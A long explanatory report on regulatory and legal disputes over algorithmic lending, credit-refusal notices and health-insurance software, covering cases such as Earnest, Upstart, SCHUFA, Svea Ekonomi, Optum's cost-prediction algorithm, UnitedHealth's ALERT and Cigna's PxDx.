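Earnest must set up a team to oversee its algorithms and must let employees report suspected bias without reprisal. It must test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. If employees still judge applications, the company must train them, control their overrides and review their decisions annually.

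The record-keeping duties would make a future investigation much easier. Earnest must keep an inventory of its underwriting models that lists each model's training data, settings, dates of use and test results. For every application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the outcome and the price. It must also record whether borrowers later fell behind or defaulted. With estimates of applicants' race or sex, investigators could then run the repayment check that was missing from New York's Apple Card report.

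Earnest may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any model. It may not automatically reject people who lack a green card, and it may not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. It must also adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and that every reason on a refusal notice is accurate. The settlement does not define "interpretable", so the company and the state could disagree about how complex a model may be.

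The company had 180 days to review its compliance, another 90 to correct any problems, and 60 more to report to the attorney general. It must then report annually for three years, and the state can demand the underlying data on Massachusetts customers. Earnest does not have to publish any of this. The $2.5 million went to the state, which can choose whether to use some of it to compensate consumers. The settlement does not expressly require Earnest to look for less discriminatory alternatives, the issue that eventually divided Upstart and its critics.

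### The complaint against Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model assesses applicants for partner banks. By 2020 the model had more than 1,500 inputs, including one based on where the applicant had gone to college.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the effect of that input by applying for dozens of loans in the name of an invented man. Each application described a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, and the group changed only his college, KPBS (2020) reported. Refinancing a student loan over five years would cost him $3,499 more as a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than as a graduate of New York University, according to the group's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*.

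The test changed only the college, so it provided better evidence than the Apple Card couples had. But it could not show how Black applicants fared overall, because it covered one kind of applicant and the model used many other inputs.

Upstart called the study inaccurate and misleading but, according to the senators' review, did not dispute the Howard figure. It told the senators that its model grouped colleges by their students' average admission-test scores, and that this measure was less closely related to race than ordinary credit scores. Black people made up an estimated 18% of its applicants from the lowest group of colleges and 11% of those from the highest. When applicants were grouped by credit score, the share fell from 25% in the lowest band to 8% in the highest. The senators objected that a college's average describes other students, and said a lender should judge applicants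 on their own records.

Upstart also had test results. In 2017 the CFPB had given it a "no-action letter", a statement that the bureau did not intend to recommend action against the company under the credit law. In return, Upstart sent the bureau the results of quarterly discrimination tests, and it passed all those for 2018 and 2019. The main test compared its model with a more traditional one that Upstart built to specifications agreed with the bureau. In 2019, Upstart's model approved 46% more Black applicants and 46% more white applicants than the traditional model would have.

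Those figures show wider access to credit but no narrowing of the relative gap. If both groups' approval rates rise by 46%, the ratio between them stays the same, so Upstart could pass the test while keeping whatever disparity the traditional model had. The senators made a related objection, saying Upstart should compare Black and Hispanic applicants with similar white applicants.

In July 2020 the senators asked the CFPB to examine lenders' use of educational data and, if appropriate, open investigations, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2020). In their review, they also urged the bureau to withdraw Upstart's letter. The bureau instead issued a new one on November 30. The next day, Upstart signed an agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organization. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020),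 made the law firm Relman Colfax an independent monitor with access to Upstart's data but no power to order changes.

### What the monitor found

Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by admission-test scores and used their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority were, on average, treated the same as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model. Nobody has established whether the practice that prompted the complaint widened the racial gap in approvals.

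Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes the firm's tests of the model. The firm estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, then divided each group's approval rate by the rate for white applicants. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The firm treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for a less discriminatory model. Unlike New York's regulator, it did not hold credit characteristics constant, reasoning that even an input that predicts repayment might have a substitute that works as well and does less harm.

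The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still below it a year later. The public reports don't give the exact figure. Gaps in interest rates were below the firm's threshold for concern, and no single input appeared to act as a proxy for race. The firm could not rule out that the model combined several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy, because it tested the inputs one at a time.

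Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well explain the gap, but it doesn't show whether Upstart could have narrowed it, so the monitor looked for less discriminatory versions of the model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two, Model 2 and Model 4.

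| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both versions reduced the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees under either version, while the banks and investors that funded the loans would have expected to earn less. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment correctly, which Relman Colfax doubted because it had found signs that the model overestimated defaults.

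The firm would probably have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4 as too inaccurate. But Upstart updated its own model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm could only recommend a method for choosing future models.

### Why Upstart rejected the key recommendation

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to tell whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Upstart divides past loans into batches, trains a model on all but one batch, and measures its errors on the batch it left out. It repeats this for every batch. To compare two models, it tests both on the same batches and averages the differences. Because a batch that is hard to predict tends to be hard for both models, much of the random variation cancels out and the test can detect very small differences.

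Relman Colfax calculated from five batches that the existing model's average error had a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure if Upstart repeated the exercise on similar data. The firm would accept any alternative model whose average error fell within those 10 points, provided the model met its other conditions. It argued that Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it put the existing model into use.

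The 10-point allowance is hard to defend as a general rule. It measures how precisely Upstart knows its model's average error, which has little to do with how much extra error its investors can tolerate. The allowance also shrinks as the number of batches grows. The firm estimates it would be about 5 points with 15 batches. With enough data it would approach zero, leaving almost no room for a fairer model.

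The firm had better evidence for Model 2 itself. The model predicted defaults as well as Upstart's and was less accurate only on the combined measure, which also covers early repayment. In a separate experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The firm was cautious about this result because it had used some of the later data to design the alternative.

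Upstart's approach is too strict. Its engineers optimize the existing model for this error measure, so an alternative built partly to reduce racial gaps will usually score at least slightly worse. Upstart also typically replaced a model only if the new one improved the average by at least one point, which suggests that very small differences are unimportant.

The argument had not been settled when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), credits Upstart with adopting nearly all of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and better tests before every model update. Upstart had also developed its own way to search for fairer models, which it planned to use mainly when a group's ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax did not check whether this method worked. It acknowledged that a court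 might accept Upstart's standard, but warned that under such a strict rule even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

### What public data could not show about Navy Federal

Outsiders usually have far less information than Relman Colfax did. In December 2023, CNN analyzed the public mortgage data for Navy Federal, the largest US credit union. CU Times (2023) reported that in 2022 Navy Federal approved 77% of white applicants for conventional mortgages, 56% of Latino applicants and 48% of Black applicants. By the monitor's measure, the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate was about 0.62. McGraw Hill's *Navy Federal Credit Union Denied Over 50% of Black Loan Applicants* (2024) reports that the gap between Black and white applicants was the widest among the 50 largest mortgage lenders.

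When CNN controlled for more than a dozen factors, including income, debt, loan amount and property value, Black applicants were still more than twice as likely as white applicants to be refused, according to the complaint in *Navy Federal lending lawsuit* (2024). Navy Federal replied that the analysis "does not accurately reflect our practices", ESG Dive reported.

The public data omit applicants' credit scores, which could explain some or all of the remaining gap. They also don't include the credit union's model or show how much employees relied on it. CNN's analysis was good grounds for an investigation, but it could not establish whether the gap was caused by a model, a lending policy, employees' choices or differences in credit history.

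Applicants sued within days, relying heavily on CNN's figures. More than two years later, they were still trying to obtain evidence a regulator could have demanded at the start. In February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld part of a ruling against their class action and reversed the rest as premature. It sent the case back so the two sides could exchange evidence, according to CU Times' *Virginia's Fourth Circuit Judges Split Ruling in Navy Federal's Discrimination Case* (2026).

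### Faulty models or missing controls

Most of the allegations against Earnest concern the way people built, checked and overrode its models. Even its use of the cohort default rate reflected poor oversight more than an opaque model. The CFPB had warned in 2012 that using the rate could harm minority students, and in 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, took action against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient over the same input. Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015, after both warnings. Anyone who knew of them could have spotted the problem just by reading the list of inputs.

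Upstart had many of the controls that Earnest allegedly lacked. It had tested for discrimination since 2014 and reported its results to a regulator, yet the monitor found a large approval gap. In its main test, Upstart had checked whether its model was worse for minority applicants than a traditional one, so the results could not show whether a fairer model was possible.

Missing controls are also much easier to prove than unfair outcomes. An investigator can ask for the test results and find that none exist, but a case against a model's outcomes may require estimates of race, a working copy of the model and an argument about how much accuracy is acceptable. Earnest's annual tests should at least show the state whether a gap exists. If one does, Earnest could still argue, as Upstart did, that every fairer model is slightly less accurate.

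## What must a lender tell the person it refused?

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and it applies whether or not anyone suspects discrimination. An investigator can enforce it without resolving the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that Upstart and its monitor disagreed about. European data protection law gives people a related right when software refuses them, and two German authorities have fined financial companies for answering too vaguely.

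### The American duty to give reasons

A lender must send an adverse action notice, the letter that gives its reasons, when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens the account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Low starting limits, like those on the Apple Card, don't require a notice.

Regulation B and its official commentary, which the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes at length, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". If the age of someone's car counted heavily against them, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender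 does not have to explain how or why a factor counted.

Suppose a lender's model rejects a musician's application for an $8,000 loan, mainly because of late payments on a car loan, high credit card balances and the musician's occupation. Both notices below are invented.

| Invented notice that complies | Invented notice that is empty |
|---|---|
| We have refused your application for an $8,000 personal loan. Our main reasons were late payments on your car loan, high balances on your credit cards compared with their limits, and your occupation (musician). | We have refused your application for an $8,000 personal loan. You did not meet our internal lending standards. Our automated system did not give you the score needed for approval. |

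Regulation B expressly bars a lender from giving only the explanations in the empty notice, which are its internal standards and the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. With the other notice, the musician can check whether the late payments are a mistake, pay down the cards or look for a lender that doesn't consider occupation. The musician still cannot tell which factor counted most, or whether fixing one would have changed the result.

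A lender can also send the refusal without the reasons and tell the applicant how to get them. The applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to the template in Plainstamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*.

Many refusal letters include reason codes, short standard statements of the factors that lowered a person's credit score. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four factors behind it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors explain the score, which may be only one thing the lender considered. Listing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

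Courts have given two main purposes for the duty to tell applicants why they were refused. Applicants who know the reasons can correct an error or improve their finances. Lenders who know they must give reasons are less likely to discriminate, since they would have to admit it or lie.

### The guidance that complexity is no excuse

By 2022, some lenders could not readily tell which factors had caused a refusal because their models were so complex. The CFPB told them that they owed specific and accurate reasons like every other lender, and that the law did not permit them to use a model that made this impossible. The bureau added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defense.

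The sample forms in Regulation B include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In September 2023 the CFPB explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* that lenders may not rely on the checklist if the reasons on it are not the real ones. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, according to BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*. The bureau thought specific reasons mattered more with complex models because people do not expect a lender to use information from outside their application and credit file, especially if it has no obvious link to money.

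This was mostly a reminder, since the official commentary already barred lenders from ticking the closest reason on a form when the form didn't list the true one. Earnest's employees allegedly did roughly that with their drop-down menu.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 and 2023 circulars on May 12, 2025, in a mass withdrawal of 67 guidance documents. In a letter to members of Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which advocates for low-income consumers, pointed out that the bureau had not withdrawn the guidance on its merits. The circulars were policy statements for agencies that enforce the law, and the provisions they quoted are still in force. The April 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B did not change the sections on adverse action notices and record-keeping, according to the center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation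 B* (2026).

Regulation B makes no exception for complex models, so the argument a lender could now make, that the bureau no longer objects to unexplained refusals by such models, seems weak. The withdrawal matters more for the bureau's conclusion that a lender may not use a model it cannot explain. The regulation does not explicitly ban such use, and a court could penalize a lender for faulty notices without ordering it to stop using the model.

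The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires reasons only for credit decisions, so it does not cover a landlord who rejects a tenant or a bank that refuses to open a checking account. If the landlord or bank used a report from a credit bureau or similar company, it must name that company and tell the person how to get a free copy of their file, but it does not have to identify what in the file caused the refusal. The National Consumer Law Center says landlords often fail to send even this notice, and many courts have held that consumers cannot sue over a missing notice. The group wants Congress to require reasons in these cases too, and to make companies disclose when an AI model contributed to a refusal.

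### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when one is needed to enter into a contract, and it must then let the person contest the result and have a human review it. Under Article 15, a person who asks is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

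An American lender must give reasons for a refusal even if a loan officer made the decision without software, whereas Article 22 applies only where no human had a real part in the decision. However, the European rules also apply outside credit, for example to employers and insurers.

Limiting the rules to solely automated decisions gives two companies that share the work an obvious defense. If a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank uses it to decide on a loan, the bureau can say it made no decision, and the bank can say it does not know how the bureau calculated the score. The applicant may then get no explanation.

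The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA uses a proprietary algorithm to assign each person to a group with comparable characteristics, then predicts that the person will behave as the group has (Mondaq, *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*). A German court asked whether producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it decisively (Stiftung Datenschutz, 2024).

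On December 7, 2023, the court ruled that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions of Article 22, as set out in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court gave weight to the fact that, in practice, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case.

The ruling closes the gap between bureau and bank. However, *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* (Hoffmann, 2023) points out that it leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how a company could prove that. A bank might have an employee look at each score and call the decision human. The court's reasoning suggests checking this by counting how often the bank lends to people with low scores. If its employees almost never approve such loans, their involvement should make little difference.

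### The Berlin and Hamburg fines

The Berlin case began when a customer applied online for a credit card. The bank asked for his personal details, income and occupation. Its software combined his answers with outside data and refused him without giving any particular reason. He had a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income, so he doubted the result and asked the bank about it.

The bank replied with general remarks about its scoring process, unrelated to his application, and would not tell him why it considered him a poor credit risk. He complained to Berlin's data protection authority, the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, which describes the case in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*.

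The authority found that the applicant could not tell what data the bank had used or which criteria he had failed to meet, so he had no sensible way to contest the decision. It held that a bank must tell a refused applicant the decisive reasons, including the data used, the factors that counted and the criteria for refusal in that person's case. The invented notice to the musician would meet most of this requirement, but it leaves out where the lender got its information.

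The authority fined the bank €300,000. In setting the amount, it considered the bank's high turnover and its deliberate design of the application and information process. It reduced the fine because the bank admitted the violation and had already begun to change its procedures. The bank accepted the penalty. The authority did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists it as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to May 31, 2023.

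Two years later, Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI) announced a larger fine of €492,000 in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). A financial company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company's answers fell short of its legal duties. The authority did not name the company or publish the answers, so other lenders cannot easily learn what was missing. The authority lowered the fine considerably because the company worked hard to improve its process and cooperated throughout. The company did not contest the result.

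Both fines are far below the GDPR's maximum. Neither authority reported that a customer eventually got a card, and neither found that the software had misjudged anyone's credit.

More complaints of this kind are likely. The privacy group noyb has accused CRIF, another credit bureau, of giving people only cursory explanations of its scores, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

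### The Finnish lender that scored sex and language

In July 2015, a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. When he asked why, it first said that the decision needed no justification. It then said that it had relied on a statistical credit rating, which did not consider his individual creditworthiness, and conceded that this might seem unfair. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination and how to avoid it* describes the case in detail.

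A man whom Svea Ekonomi had refused credit complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. The man had no record of missed payments, either with the lender or in his credit file. The rest of the decision depended on a score calculated from his age, sex, first language and place of residence. The system gave fewer points to groups in which more people had bad credit records. Men therefore scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. Svea Ekonomi had not asked about his income. It would have given him the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

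An accurate answer to his first question would have had to mention his sex and language. A duty to disclose such reasons can discourage discrimination, and may be why some firms prefer to answer vaguely.

The ombudsman tried to settle the case and then took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the lender defended its method on economic grounds. The tribunal agreed that a lender may assess creditworthiness to make a profit, but it objected to how this one did so. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) describes the tribunal's reasons. The lender should have looked at factors such as the man's income, spending, debts, assets and employment. It had not shown that living in a certain area reveals anything about a person's ability to repay. Scoring people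 by first language divided them along ethnic lines without a compelling reason. Age might have been a fair consideration in assessing young applicants, but the lender had not used it that way.

On March 21, 2018, the tribunal prohibited the practice as multiple discrimination and set a fine of €100,000, which Svea Ekonomi would have to pay only if it disobeyed. The lender had half a year to comply, according to MTV Uutiset. It argued publicly that no outside body should define a lender's criteria and said it would appeal, but never did.

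The tribunal also wrote that assessing creditworthiness does not mean judging applicants solely by models built from other people's behavior. Taken literally, that would threaten much of credit scoring, because every statistical score predicts one person's behavior from that of others. On AlgorithmWatch's narrower reading, a lender may still calculate a score for someone with no credit history of their own, but may not refuse them because of that score alone.

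The same lender, Svea Ekonomi, soon faced another case. An 83-year-old man bought building supplies and expected an invoice, but the lender told him the next day that he did not qualify for credit, according to GDPR Register's *Finnish Data Protection Authority started investigation upon a data subject's complaint*. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman found that the lender's software applied an upper age limit and took no account of applicants' finances. The ombudsman rejected the age limit because age alone does not show whether someone can or will repay, according to the announcement republished by the EDPB as *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019).

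The ombudsman ordered the company to tell the complainant how the automated decision worked, what part it played in refusing him and what consequences it had for him. The company also had to change its standard notices, because applicants could not tell from them why it had refused them. The announcement mentions no fine.

Finland's financial supervisor, the FIN-FSA, reviewed consumer lenders in 2025 and found that some had still not checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law (*Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness*, 2026). Some also discarded their records of a credit assessment while the customer still had the loan. All the lenders it reviewed used income data appropriately, which Svea Ekonomi had not done in 2015. Finnish rules due to take effect in November 2026 require lenders to inform consumers of a refusal without delay and, as a rule,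 to give written grounds if asked.

### Why a missing explanation is easier to prove

The 2018 case was simple for a discrimination case over software, because the system scored sex and language directly. The ruling still came two years and eight months after the refusal. The ombudsman had to find out how the system awarded points, and presented evidence that Finnish and Swedish speakers scored differently when other variables were the same. If the system had used proxies for sex and language instead, the ombudsman would probably have needed the records of many other applicants.

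An investigator can often judge an explanation from one person's file. If a notice cites only a low score, the notice itself shows a violation of Regulation B. In Berlin, the bank's replies to one customer were enough to support the fine, and the authority did not have to decide whether he deserved a card or whether the model was fair.

Specific but false reasons take more work to detect, because the investigator must compare them with what the model used. Good records may settle this quickly. If they show that the model never received an applicant's income, "insufficient income" cannot be the reason for the refusal. Where a second program chooses the reasons, as at Earnest, the investigator also has to check whether they correctly describe how the model reached its decision.

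Checking a notice can also turn up evidence of discrimination. The investigator has to ask which inputs the model used and which ones counted against the applicant, and those inputs may include a protected trait or an obvious proxy. This makes the notice rules more important in the United States now that federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact.

An accurate notice does not make a model fair, though. Even if scoring by occupation excluded far more women than men, the musician's notice would meet the same legal standard, and nobody could discover the disparity by reading it.

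## What happened when insurers' algorithms drew public complaints?

Health insurers and hospitals use software to choose patients for extra help, question long courses of treatment and refuse claims. Several well-documented American disputes over such software involve Cigna or UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and the health-services company Optum. Some of the software did little more than count visits or match codes, but patients and their doctors could not see the rules, so to them it was as opaque as a complex lending model.

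### Choosing patients for extra care

Many hospitals run programs that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used product underestimated how ill Black patients were.

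The researchers had far better access than most outsiders get. They worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the software's inputs and risk scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, along with medical records showing how ill those patients turned out to be.

The software used one year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the program, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

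The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs correctly will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that costs are lower because poverty keeps some people from reaching a clinic, and distrust or discrimination affects the care others receive.

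To estimate the gap's effect, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on how ill people turned out to be, which is not available when a model makes its predictions. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in what they predicted.

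| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. But the group selected this way accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money.

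Doctors had a large say in which patients enrolled, but their choices barely changed the share who were Black. That share was 19.2%. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the algorithm predict an index of cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as White patients fell by 84%. They planned to build a better measure into a future version.

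New York's regulators reacted almost at once. On October 25, 2019, two weeks before the Apple Card inquiry began, Linda Lacewell and the state's health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive about Optum's Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They also asserted that no healthcare or insurance company may "produce, rely on, or promote" an algorithm with a discriminatory effect, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). If that is right, a vendor can be held responsible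 even when its customers make the decisions.

UnitedHealth replied that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers agreed that it predicted cost well, but objected that hospitals were using a cost prediction to decide who needed care. The company's reply did not address that objection.

*New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described the letter as a first step in an investigation. Neither department appears to have published an outcome, so it is unclear what UnitedHealth showed them or whether any New York hospital stopped using the cost-based version. The only documented progress toward a fix came from the researchers' unpaid work with the manufacturer.

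### Limiting therapy

UnitedHealth's mental-health business, United Behavioral Health, ran a system called ALERT, short for Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment. Its developers built it to find patients at risk of suicide or substance abuse. According to ProPublica (2024), the company later used it to find patients it thought were having too much therapy. Ed Jones, who helped create ALERT, said this was "perverting a process that was really pretty good".

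ALERT had more than 50 algorithms, nine of which could lead to a refusal to pay. The Labor Department (2024), which oversees most employers' health plans, described the process in written answers to ProPublica. One algorithm flagged patients after 21 mental-health visits in six months. A licensed "care advocate" then called the therapist to discuss the treatment. If the advocate thought the care went beyond United's guidelines and the therapist would not change it, a reviewer with a doctorate decided whether coverage would continue.

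A person therefore decided every refusal, but the software chose whose treatment to question, and United pressed its staff to act on those choices. Regulators alleged in court that United paid advocates bonuses for productivity and pushed them to cut back treatment or refer it for review in 20% of their cases. At one point advocates referred 40%. The reviews usually lasted less than 12 minutes. Former advocates told ProPublica that clearly inappropriate care was rare and that they mostly questioned patients who had passed a set number of sessions.

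The Labor Department and New York's attorney general began investigating around 2016. The department says complaints from patients or therapists did not prompt its investigation, but it will not disclose what did. A class action over United's mental-health coverage had been running since 2014. The department declined to tell ProPublica whether that case had prompted the investigation.

The investigators relied on the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008, which bars health plans from limiting mental-health care more strictly than physical care. They compared United's procedures for the two types of care. United applied this kind of review to all outpatient psychotherapy but to only a handful of medical and surgical services, according to the attorney general's announcement, reprinted in MHANYS's *Settlement Agreement with United Healthcare and Timothy’s Law* (2021).

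Comparing United's rules for therapy with its rules for other care was much easier than making the comparisons in the lending cases, because investigators could read both sets of rules side by side. They also did not have to show that any particular patient needed more sessions, and ProPublica notes that they did not specifically address in their court filings whether the refusals met medical guidelines. The comparison could show that United treated therapy more harshly, but not how many of the refusals were medically wrong.

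The agencies found that between 2013 and 2020, United refused to pay for more than 34,000 therapy sessions worth $8 million in New York alone. They also said United had calculated that it saved about $330 per member each time it used the program. Some patients ended up in the hospital after losing their therapy.

United settled in August 2021 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $13.6 million in restitution and a $2.1 million fine, according to Insurance Journal's *UnitedHealth Pays Restitution, Fine to Settle Charges It Illegally Denied Coverage* (2021). UnitedHealthcare's *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information* shows that New York filed and settled its lawsuit on the same day, so no judge ruled on the allegations. The Labor Department said it had given up the chance of a court ruling because it thought repaying patients was more important.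 An administrator had sent out the $13.6 million by May 2022, according to *New York attorney general awards $13.6M to consumers denied mental healthcare coverage* from Becker's.

Much of that money had nothing to do with the algorithms. United had also cut its payments for therapy by 25% for psychologists with PhDs and by 35% for therapists with master's degrees. According to The Kennedy Forum's *A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare’s Recent Parity Settlements*, two private class actions challenged those cuts, and the court combined them with the government cases for settlement. ProPublica reports just over $4 million in restitution and penalties, apparently for ALERT alone. If so, United paid well under the $8 million in therapy it had refused to cover in New York.

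### Why the practice continued elsewhere

California's health-plan regulator had cited United over ALERT in 2018, and the Massachusetts attorney general had restricted its use in 2020 through an agreement that covered just one large health plan. Each state could protect only its own residents. In the 2021 settlement, United agreed to stop using ALERT for psychotherapy in New York and not to start a similar program there until at least 2023.

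The Labor Department's reach was wider, but federal law bars it from enforcing the parity act directly against an insurance company. It won nationwide changes for self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims and hires a company such as United to run the plan. The department has to leave enforcement to others when an employer buys insurance from United, or when a state pays United to cover people on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes.

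By 2024 Optum was running a program called Outpatient Care Engagement. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, it flagged patients who had more than 30 sessions in eight months, or two sessions a week for at least six weeks. The former director of ALERT oversaw the program, and its staff called therapists from the same phone number ALERT had used, with nearly the same script. Optum expected savings of up to $52 million, partly from its efforts to reduce unusually heavy use of care. The program mostly covered people whose plans the earlier cases had not reached.

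Optum told ProPublica that the program was separate from ALERT and complied with the law. In about 20 state Medicaid programs, Optum reviewed ordinary therapy through "consultations," which it said were voluntary and could not lead to a refusal. Tennessee's Medicaid agency described the reviews there in the same way.

In about 18 states and Washington, D.C., the company still questioned whether therapy was medically necessary for people covered by both Medicare and Medicaid, whose plans are not subject to the parity law. Jordan Bracht, a therapist in Oklahoma, had two such patients who needed therapy twice a week. A care advocate left her a message saying that the case would go to a reviewer if she did not respond within a week.

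As far as the public evidence shows, the settlement worked where it applied. ProPublica did not report that United had broken its terms. But an insurer that operates in every state can lose a case in one and use similar software in another. The investigators also could not make their findings binding on the agencies that oversee the remaining plans. ProPublica reported that a federal audit found in 2024 that states were failing to make sure Medicaid insurers followed the parity law.

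### Refusing claims in bulk

In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by one of its doctors, which said the test was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would most likely have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled in his favor and Cigna paid.

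ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, used his case in a March 2023 investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, each paired with the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. Software compares each claim with the list and sends mismatches to a company doctor, who can reject them in batches with an electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to reject 50 claims.

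Internal spreadsheets showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter had rejected about 121,000. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The time records suggested that nobody had opened the files, whether or not the rejections were correct, so they were stronger evidence than any one patient's story.

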